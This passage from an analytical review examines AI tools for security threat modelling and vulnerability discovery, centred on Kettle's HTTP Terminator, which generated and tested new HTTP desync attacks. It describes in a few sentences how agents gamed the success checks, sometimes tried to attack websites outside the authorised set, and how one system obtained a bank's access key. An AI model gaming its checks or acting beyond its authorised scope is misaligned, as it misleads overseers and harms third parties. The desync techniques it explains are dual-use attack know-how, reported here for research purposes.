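| STRIDE category | 6 | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10 category | 10 | 90.0% |
| Attack technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue | Hundreds | 49.9% |
| CWE entry | Hundreds | 39.1% |
| AWS services affected | 146 in the dataset | 56.0% |

The near-perfect STRIDE score may say very little about threat modelling ability. The scores seem to compare category labels, since Munshi and colleagues attribute some low ones to models' trouble classifying ATT&CK codes. If so, a model could score 100% on STRIDE by reporting one threat of each kind for every design, without reading any of them. The lower scores may understate a model's ability, because it might describe a threat correctly but choose a neighbouring CWE entry. The score for affected services is probably the most useful of the five, since it depends on the particular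 design. GPT-4.1 missed nearly half of those services.

Diagrams may help models identify how parts connect. Without worked examples, adding the diagram code raised the score for affected services by about seven points for GPT-4.1 and eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores for ATT&CK barely changed. But the diagram code also names the services, so the models may just have copied more names.

The formula also ignores threats the experts didn't list. Suppose the experts list 20 threats. A model that reports 18 of them and nothing else scores 90%, and so does a model that reports the same 18 along with 200 that don't apply. A real threat that both experts missed would earn no credit. *ACSE-Eval* therefore measures how many of the experts' threats a model finds, but it can't show whether the model finds new ones. All six models are also several generations old.

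A more recent system, *ThreatForest* (2026), uses language models to write attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. A panel of language models scored the results, and another model challenged the scores. The researchers acknowledge that the panel could share blind spots with the model that wrote the trees. They didn't measure how often the system invents threats that don't apply. They also point out that real systems tend to be larger than their test cases, with older components and unusual custom software, and those are the conditions in which a team would most want help with a design.

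### Codex Security's threat model

Codex Security, one of the AI scanners that curl's developers used, drafts a threat model before it searches for vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the scanner analyses the code to work out what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. People can edit this draft, which the scanner then uses as context while searching. It ranks its findings by likely effect on that system, tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment where possible, and proposes fixes.

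OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends that users list entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data, assumptions about authentication, and the areas they want reviewed first. Its example describes a publicly accessible service for changing accounts that relies on one internal service to check identities and another to record billing changes. The example includes a request to review trust between the services, which directs the scanner to where the bank's flaw and the password-reset flaw both lie.

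However, a threat model drafted from code may describe a flaw as intended behaviour. If the login service never asks for a phone code after a password reset, someone who knows that it should has to add that rule to the draft. OpenAI advises users to edit the threat model first when findings miss the areas they care about, but a team that has never thought about the phone code won't notice that the rule is missing.

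OpenAI defines a threat model as a summary of how a repository (one collection of code) works. If the reset and login services have separate repositories, each threat model has to record its service's assumptions about the other. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* invites users to edit the model to reflect how they deploy the application, so they can add these assumptions there. Reproducing the flaw would also take a test environment with both services and a customer whose account requires a phone code.

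OpenAI's results are hard to interpret. In 30 days, the scanner examined more than 1.2 million code changes for its test users and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many of these the users confirmed. It also says that false positive rates fell by more than half during the trial but gives no starting rate, so they could have fallen from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%.

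The announcement's examples are more informative. It lists 16 CVEs, seven of them for memory errors. Others are closer to the password-reset table. One program let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, and another failed to replace a user's session after a password change. OpenAI says that early use on its own systems uncovered a critical authentication flaw between tenants, the customers who share one system. The scanner can evidently find the kinds of missing checks that a threat model lists, although these flaws all look like new instances of known classes.

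The announcement doesn't separate the threat model's effect from that of the underlying model or the validation step. OpenAI could measure the threat model's effect by scanning the same code with no threat model, with the automatic draft, and with a version the developers had corrected. Fan and colleagues measured the value of Bulkhead's patterns similarly, by removing them.

### Flaws that manual review found in generated services

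*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, compared tools with manual review on newer software. Khan had three language models write 75 small web services for tasks such as handling payments and controlling access by role. Two conventional analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, checked the code, and the fuzzer Schemathesis tested the running services. Khan reviewed 30 of the services by hand and attacked them, and found 45 vulnerabilities in 22 of them.

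That is a high rate, but it isn't an estimate of how many of the 75 were vulnerable, because Khan chose the three services with the fewest confirmed tool findings and the three with the most for each task. Some services with no tool findings still failed the manual tests.

Several of the missed faults were logic bugs:

- In some role-based services, the registration function accepted a role from the user, so anyone could register as an administrator. The request had a valid format, and the tools had no rule about who may assign roles.
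- One payment service checked whether a customer had already paid, then took the payment, without locking the order between the two steps. Simultaneous requests could charge the same order more than once.
- One service read and checked the whole of a request before checking whether the sender had permission. A stranger could exhaust its memory with a very large request.

Khan describes the most serious failures as failures of isolation. A service written by DeepSeek V3.2 sent notifications to any address a user supplied, including addresses inside its own network, which let outsiders probe the database server. Khan notes that the part that receives events and the part that sends requests were each written correctly. The fault came from connecting them without deciding which addresses the service should be allowed to contact.

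This is the closest the thesis comes to an architectural flaw. A programmer could fix it locally with a list of permitted addresses, or the designers could put the database on a network that the service can't reach freely. The role bug is easier to classify, because removing one field from the registration form's data model fixes it. Judged by where the repair goes, most of these faults are implementation bugs, though Khan calls some of them architectural. All of them belong to known classes, and the services average about 190 to 300 lines of code per task, which leaves little room for complicated architecture.

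The comparison also gave the human reviewer several advantages. The fuzzer scanned as an anonymous visitor in 75 of its 88 runs. It never logged in to the role-based services, because only an administrator could create users and Khan deliberately didn't supply an account. Some of its misses therefore came from configuration problems of the kind Invicti lists, not from limits on what a fuzzer can detect. Khan could read the code and worked from a written checklist that included gaining another user's privileges and sending requests to internal addresses. As in the medical-record tests, the human reviewer knew many of the rules in advance.

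Khan didn't test an AI scanner. Running one on the same 30 services, with and without the checklist, would show how much of the manual review's success came from the written rules.

### Deciding whether a listed threat is real

A threat is not necessarily a vulnerability. For example, "Someone who reads the customer's email could reset the password" is true of almost every service that sends reset links. To decide whether the threat matters for a particular design, a reviewer has to establish whether a check already limits the damage and whether the owners accept the remaining risk. A model can list many plausible threats without establishing either.

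The studies settled it in different ways, and each way leaves something out.

| Source | What decided that a finding was real | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, planned tests | The software failed a test of a written requirement | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Elder and colleagues | Researchers' review, with later feedback from OpenMRS | Flaws that none of the four techniques exposed |
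| Munshi and colleagues | A match with the experts' list | Genuine threats that the experts missed |
| *ThreatForest* | Scores from a panel of language models | Errors that the models share |
| Khan | Code review and attacks on the running service | Designs that nobody has built yet |
| OpenAI, where possible | Reproduction in an isolated environment | Flaws that need parts missing from that environment |

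A working attack is the strongest evidence in the table, but it requires running software, and much of the value of threat modelling comes from finding a flaw before anyone builds the system. Even a working attack doesn't establish how serious a flaw is. OpenMRS gave low priority to error messages that reveal details of its source code, because anyone can already read the code. The same messages might matter a great deal to a company that keeps its code secret.

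None of these sources reports a new class of architectural flaw, whether found by a person or a model. The evaluations of threat models couldn't have reliably identified one either, because an experts' list includes only the threats the experts thought of, and a panel of models may reject an unfamiliar threat as easily as an invented one. The evidence on new instances of known classes is better but indirect, since most of it comes from testing finished code and depends on a broad definition of "design flaw".

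Researchers could get better evidence by testing reviewers on pairs of designs, as Ding and colleagues tested models on pairs of functions. One version of the password-reset design would require a phone code after a reset, and the other would not. A reviewer who only recites standard threats would report the flaw in both. Independent experts could then judge any threats that aren't in the answer key, without knowing whether a person or a model suggested them, so that reviewers could also get credit for real flaws the key omits.

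## An AI system built to invent new web attacks

The scans and design reviews described so far found no new class of vulnerability, but most were unlikely to recognise one. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which sells the web-testing toolkit Burp Suite, built a system called the HTTP Terminator to search for new kinds of attack. Kettle (2026) reports in *Can AI do novel security research?* that the system found about 700 vulnerable websites and led him to what he considers a new class of vulnerability, Shared-Parser Confusion. Stenberg, by contrast, had said that nobody at curl had seen an AI report a new kind of flaw.

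### How two servers can disagree about a request

Browsers and websites exchange requests and responses through a protocol called HTTP. On a large website, a front-end server usually receives every visitor's requests and passes them to a back-end server, which prepares the responses. With version 1.1 of HTTP, the front end may send many visitors' requests along one shared connection, one after another. The back end uses the length given in each request to tell where it ends and the next begins, and HTTP/1.1 has more than one way to specify that length.

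In an HTTP desync attack, also called request smuggling, an attacker sends an oddly written request that the front end and back end parse differently. For example, the front end may parse the request as having a 40-byte body and forward all of it, while the back end parses it as having no body. The back end then treats the 40 bytes as the start of the next request and joins them to whatever the next visitor sends, which lets the attacker alter a stranger's request. In a worse version, the back end sends two responses where the front end expects one, and the responses that follow go to the wrong people. The attacker may then receive a response meant for someone else, often containing that person's login credentials.

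Hallberg and Patterson call the general pattern a parser differential, in which two parts of a system interpret the same input differently. A server that misreads a valid length has an implementation bug, which its makers can fix, but the misreading harms other visitors only because their requests share a connection. In *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, Kettle (2025) argued that this arrangement is inherently insecure and that six years of attempted mitigations had hidden the problem without fixing it. He recommends using HTTP/2 or a later version between the servers.

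The HTTP Terminator found a flaw shared by many products from BeyondTrust, which makes remote-access software, but an attacker could exploit it only where the front end forwarded a particular kind of request.

This is also why Kettle tested live websites. An AI that has one server's code can easily produce unusual requests that the server misreads, but most of them would be harmless in any realistic combination of servers. Twenty front-end products and fifty back-end products would make 1,000 pairs, not counting differences in their settings. One of the system's ideas worked on exactly one website, which seemed to combine Akamai and Microsoft servers in an unconventional way.

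### What counted as new

Kettle set out to find new triggers, new patterns, new classes of desync, and new ways to exploit a desync. A trigger is a particular oddity in a request that makes servers interpret it differently, and a pattern is a more general kind of oddity. He gave more weight to triggers that worked on several different servers, because one that works on a single product may only reflect a bug in that product.

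By the definitions used here, a new trigger, however original, exposes new instances of a known class. The CWE catalogue already has an entry for desync, and GCVE's public vulnerability database page for that entry, *Inconsistent Interpretation of HTTP Requests ('HTTP Request/Response Smuggling')*, lists 710 vulnerabilities.

PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) explains that Kettle chose desync because he had studied these attacks for four years and would notice if the system presented a public technique as its own discovery. That is a safeguard, but it also means that Kettle did most of the judging of a system he had built himself.

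### Asking models to rediscover an unpublished technique

Kettle first looked for a task that was difficult for the best models. He asked them to come up with a technique that he had invented and tested but never published, so no model could have learned it from his papers. Most tests on known CVEs can't rule out that a model learned the answer from published work.

The technique detects whether a front end rewrites part of a request before passing it on. Nearly all servers limit the length of a header, a line of information at the top of a request. If the front end replaces some characters with longer ones, the header reaches the back end's limit sooner. In Kettle's example, the limit appeared to fall from 64,040 characters to 64,030, so the front end must have added ten bytes.

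| What the models received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A broad question about detecting rewriting | 0% |
| A question about one kind of rewriting, with one poor answer ruled out | 5% |
| A related technique as inspiration | 0% |
| The same inspiration, with newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

Kettle had derived the ruler from the related technique, which compares a server's response times for a name of the maximum permitted length and a name one character longer. Kettle had reused the idea of exploiting a length limit, but the models kept returning to the technique's other idea, measuring time.

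The percentages are hard to interpret because Kettle doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were 20 in each condition, a true success rate of 5% would produce no successes about 36% of the time, so the drop from 5% to 0% could be chance. The later rise to 30% would be much less likely to be chance. But he doesn't report how the newer models did without the hint, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from using the hint better and how much from the models being stronger in general. His observation that the answers fixated on timing is better evidence of anchoring than the scores are.

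Extra context helped Mythos 5 find logic bugs and Bulkhead find container escapes, but that context pointed directly to what they were looking for, while Kettle's hint mixed the useful idea with a distracting one. Descriptions of known attacks may therefore make a scanner better at finding new instances of those attacks and worse at proposing new classes. None of these studies measured both effects in one system.

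### From 138 specifications to 30,000 candidates

When Kettle began asking for new triggers, he left out the usual names for desync attacks, hoping for more original answers. But the first trigger was still an old one, and many others looked as if they came straight from his own papers. Even the best were not original, though they were obscure enough to fool someone new to the field. Running the same request 10,000 times would not have produced 10,000 different ideas.

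His solution was to have the system draw inspiration from technical specifications, as human researchers do, but in very small pieces. The system split 138 specifications, covering HTTP and the email protocol SMTP, into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. For each fragment, a model had to write one to five candidate triggers that used it. Removing duplicates left 30,000 triggers, about two per fragment.

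A short fragment contains little that could distract the model, and using 15,000 of them gives it many places to start. The fragments also lead it to parts of a specification that an expert would skip. One fragment was a sentence about a format that the specification allows in a certain kind of response. Kettle was looking for ways to attack with requests, and he writes that he would never have given the sentence much attention. The model proposed putting the format into a request anyway. Its proposal failed on every website, but a simpler version worked on several server products and revealed more than 200 vulnerable websites, over a quarter of the total.

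Kettle presents the fragments as the solution to anchoring, and the change in output supports him. But he didn't compare the fragments with longer extracts under the same conditions, and he doesn't say how many of the 30,000 candidates worked anywhere. The share of good ideas may have been tiny, though that matters little when testing is automatic and takes few resources.

### A test that doesn't specify the failure

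The system ran the candidates day and night against 30,000 websites whose owners permit security testing, through bug bounty programmes or disclosure policies. It sent each domain less than one request per second.

To judge a candidate t, it used a harmless request v that normally gets a consistent response. It sent t to the front end, sent v over a separate connection, and checked whether

response(v after t) ≠ response(v alone)

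The invariant is that one visitor's request must not change the response another visitor gets. Checking it means comparing two runs, as with the stronger ownership rule for the records service.

Kettle points out that this oracle doesn't depend on what the changed response looks like, so it can detect kinds of desync that he doesn't know exist. A more conventional test would send a request in a known attack format and look for that format's usual effect. It could miss a fault with an unfamiliar mechanism, which might have a different effect. The HTTP Terminator ran such tests only as a second step, to see whether a finding matched a known class.

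An oracle this open can raise false alarms by coincidence. Testing 30,000 candidates on 30,000 websites takes 900 million tests. If a website's response changed for an unrelated reason in one test in a million, a single pass would produce about 900 false alarms, more than the number of vulnerable sites. The system repeated its tests, and repeating a suspicious test removes nearly all of these false alarms if the disturbances are independent.

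It also combined triggers with each other and with random changes, which could eventually produce over a billion variants per website. Trying them all on one site at less than one request per second would take more than 30 years, so the published results cover a small part of the possible variants.

The oracle detects any flaw that lets an attacker change another visitor's response, whatever the cause. It would not detect the bank's missing ownership check, because exploiting that flaw leaves other visitors' responses unchanged.

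Running Kettle's test on 30,000 randomly altered requests would show how much the language model's ideas contributed. *The Silent Danger in HTTP* describes HDHunter, a fuzzer that looks for differences in how HTTP software interprets the same messages. It found 17 new desync vulnerabilities in 19 implementations, so a good differential oracle can find many vulnerabilities with generated inputs. Kettle's interest in such oracles also predates current AI. Black Hat's *James Kettle*, a speaker biography from early in his career at PortSwigger, mentions his work on detecting "unknown classes of vulnerabilities".

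### Proving that an attack works

Once the system had its 700 or so vulnerable websites, agents tried to demonstrate real harm on them. They were poor at it at first. Kettle calls the models' understanding of desync exploitation "terrible", and says that even the strongest mistook normal server behaviour for a vulnerability, as novices do. The agents also bypassed his checks. For example, an agent had to describe the victim's response so that a program could recognise a stolen copy, but some agents gave a description that matched the attacker's own response.

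Kettle moved the test for success into fixed code that the model couldn't change, and closed the loopholes one by one until the system produced no false positives.

The agents also produced a new exploitation technique. When asked how to make one type of desync attack more reliable, an agent proposed sixteen ideas, and the system tested each one on every target. One worked by removing the timing problem that had made the attack unreliable. Kettle was surprised that the other fifteen failed but moved on without investigating, so a fault in the testing may have hidden some good ideas.

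Testing on live systems caused problems. While developing one demonstration, the AI system accidentally obtained a bank's long-lived access key. Agents also sometimes tried to attack websites outside the authorised set.

### How one finding led to another

The last stage, which Kettle calls the cascade, uses each discovery as the starting point for the next. He went through one such chain by hand. It began when a bug in the test program garbled a candidate, and the garbled version made an investment website leak the contents of its memory. The oracle detected the leak only because it happened to change the response's status code.

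Kettle realised that the system was causing other dangerous behaviour and ignoring it. He added a check for responses that mix text with binary data. The check revealed more memory leaks and a website that sent two responses to a single request. He calls this response forking and considers it a new class of desync, because it doesn't depend on a disagreement about length. He couldn't exploit it on that site, so it remains hypothetical.

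While looking for a case he could exploit, he added more checks. These flagged a previously unknown vulnerability in Apache Traffic Server, now CVE-2026-63078. The candidate that exposed it came from a model that had not followed its instructions and had written a different kind of attack.

Another bug in the test program caused the system to miss some of its best ideas. Kettle noticed a Meta server that mishandled a request whose stated length was redundant but correct. He told two colleagues, who used the same oddity to compromise a server that handles logins for other services. Kettle then looked into why the HTTP Terminator hadn't found the flaw first. It had invented requests of this type months earlier, but the test program had garbled every one. After he fixed the bug, the system found that one of them worked on most of a bank's public servers.

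Kettle lists this pattern among the things the system "autonomously invented and proved", which is generous. The model invented it unaided, but it took three people to discover that it worked, and one of them had to repair the test.

Kettle also tried to automate the cascade. A model received the evidence for each finding and the fragment that had inspired it, and had to suggest explanations and any wider security consequences. New triggers went straight back into testing but led to only a few small findings. He reviewed the ideas for other kinds of attack, and three were valuable. One was Shared-Parser Confusion. The other two remain unproven. In one, servers copy part of a request into the first line of the response; in the other, a cache may store part of a page as though it were the whole.

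### Shared-Parser Confusion

A server that passes messages in both directions has to parse both requests and responses. The two have similar formats, so its programmers may use the same code for both. But some features of HTTP make sense only in responses. If the shared code doesn't check which kind of message it is handling, an attacker can put one of these features in a request and the server will act on it.

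The HTTP Terminator got this idea from the response format that had exposed more than 200 websites. While analysing one of these cases, the model suggested that the server was applying a response rule to requests because both went through the same parser. On some runs, it went further and proposed that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request". Kettle thought this was hugely important because it applies well beyond desync. It also explained some odd behaviour he had seen before, such as servers that act on an instruction to set a cookie when it arrives in a request.

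Kettle searched for earlier work, and the closest he found was an attack on Apache's web server by the researcher Orange Tsai, which overlaps in part but which Tsai hadn't generalised to other servers. If nobody else had either, Shared-Parser Confusion meets the definition of a new class. That judgement rests on one expert's search, though a very well-informed one. The evidence for the class is also uneven. The 200 websites show that one response-only feature can cause a desync, a known class of vulnerability. Kettle expects many more attacks in the coming years, but he gives no similar count for other features or other kinds of harm.

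It can also reasonably be called architectural. The fault comes from using the parser on requests, even though it may handle every response correctly. A programmer can block one feature with a local check, but removing the whole class from a server means changing how the parser treats requests and responses. Of the cases examined here, this one best fits the phrase "new architectural flaw".

| Result | What the system did | What people did |
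|---|---|---|
| Many new triggers | Invented them and tested them on live websites | Designed the search and the test |
| The redundant-length pattern | Invented it, and later exploited it at a bank | Noticed that it worked, and fixed the bug that had blocked it |
| More reliable exploitation | Proposed sixteen ideas and found the one that worked | Chose the problem |
| Response forking | Triggered the behaviour | Added the check that flagged it, and recognised what it was |
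| Shared-Parser Confusion | Proposed the general idea on some runs | Asked for wider consequences, recognised the idea's value and validated it |

Kettle writes of Shared-Parser Confusion, "Neither of us would have discovered it alone," which seems fair. He had seen servers obey response-only instructions before but hadn't drawn the general conclusion. The model produced that conclusion only intermittently and couldn't distinguish it from its less valuable suggestions. Kettle doesn't say how many of those other suggestions he rejected, so the error rate of the automated cascade is unknown.

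### What remained beyond the models

Kettle opens his paper by promising some discoveries "beyond AI's reach entirely", including an undisclosed technique for gathering information about a target. This appears to be the technique used to measure models in the rediscovery test. If so, it was already within AI's reach before he published, since the newer models found it in 30% of attempts.

Later in the paper, Kettle reports that models made useful small connections but struggled with broader leaps that he could see himself, even when he pushed them hard. He attributes the limits of the autonomous cascade both to the models and to the design of his testing system. He had written the checks for unusual responses directly into the program, so only he could add one. If the checks had been stored as data the system could edit, he thinks it might have been able to carry out the first chain of discoveries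 without him.

Some of these limits are probably already out of date. The newest model Kettle names is GPT-5.6 Sol. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Beating a range takes skill at carrying out attacks, where Kettle's agents were weakest. It doesn't require inventing a new class of attack, so the result is weaker evidence about the broader leaps.

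The oracle may be a more lasting limit. Kettle advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to choose topics where automated evaluation is extremely difficult. Much of system design is that hard to evaluate because its rules differ from one system to the next, whereas Kettle's invariant applies to any website.

### How far the result extends

Kettle chose the field, the source of ideas, the oracle and most of the checks, and he based the stages on his own way of working. His results therefore don't imply that a general AI scanner would find new classes of vulnerability in a codebase. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches web security, considers the method a bigger lesson than the HTTP findings and describes the AI as a research partner rather than a vulnerability scanner.

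Newer models may need less expert design. In another entry from August, PentesterLab describes how Winfunc, a team that found six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX, is removing detailed instructions from its system because current models can do more of the reasoning. But the examples given, such as memory overflows and an authorisation bypass, are known kinds of flaw, so they don't show that models also need less help to invent new ones.

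HTTP also suits this kind of experiment unusually well because it has long public specifications, many independent implementations and thousands of live websites that welcome testing. The nearest comparable case comes from the same field. Luong, Phan and Lam (2026) report that OpenAI's Codex discovered a new way to knock out most major web servers in their default configuration by combining two techniques that had been known for a decade. No equivalent of Kettle's experiment exists yet for other areas, such as operating systems or payment systems.

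PortSwigger has a commercial interest in this research. *James Kettle built an AI hacker* (Wilson, 2026), an interview that the company sponsored three months before the research was published, covers how PortSwigger would turn the work into Burp Suite features. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), on PortSwigger's own site, ends by explaining how the research shaped Burp AT, an AI product for professional testers. Because PortSwigger sells to these testers, it benefits from the conclusion that AI works best alongside an expert.

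Kettle is frank about the bugs in his test program and the luck behind several findings, and he has published the source code. Outsiders have confirmed that some of the vulnerabilities were real. Apache Traffic Server has a patch, and the bank traced its problem to a misconfigured Citrix product. Other researchers still have to test whether Shared-Parser Confusion is as new and as broad as Kettle believes, and they can now use his tool to do so.
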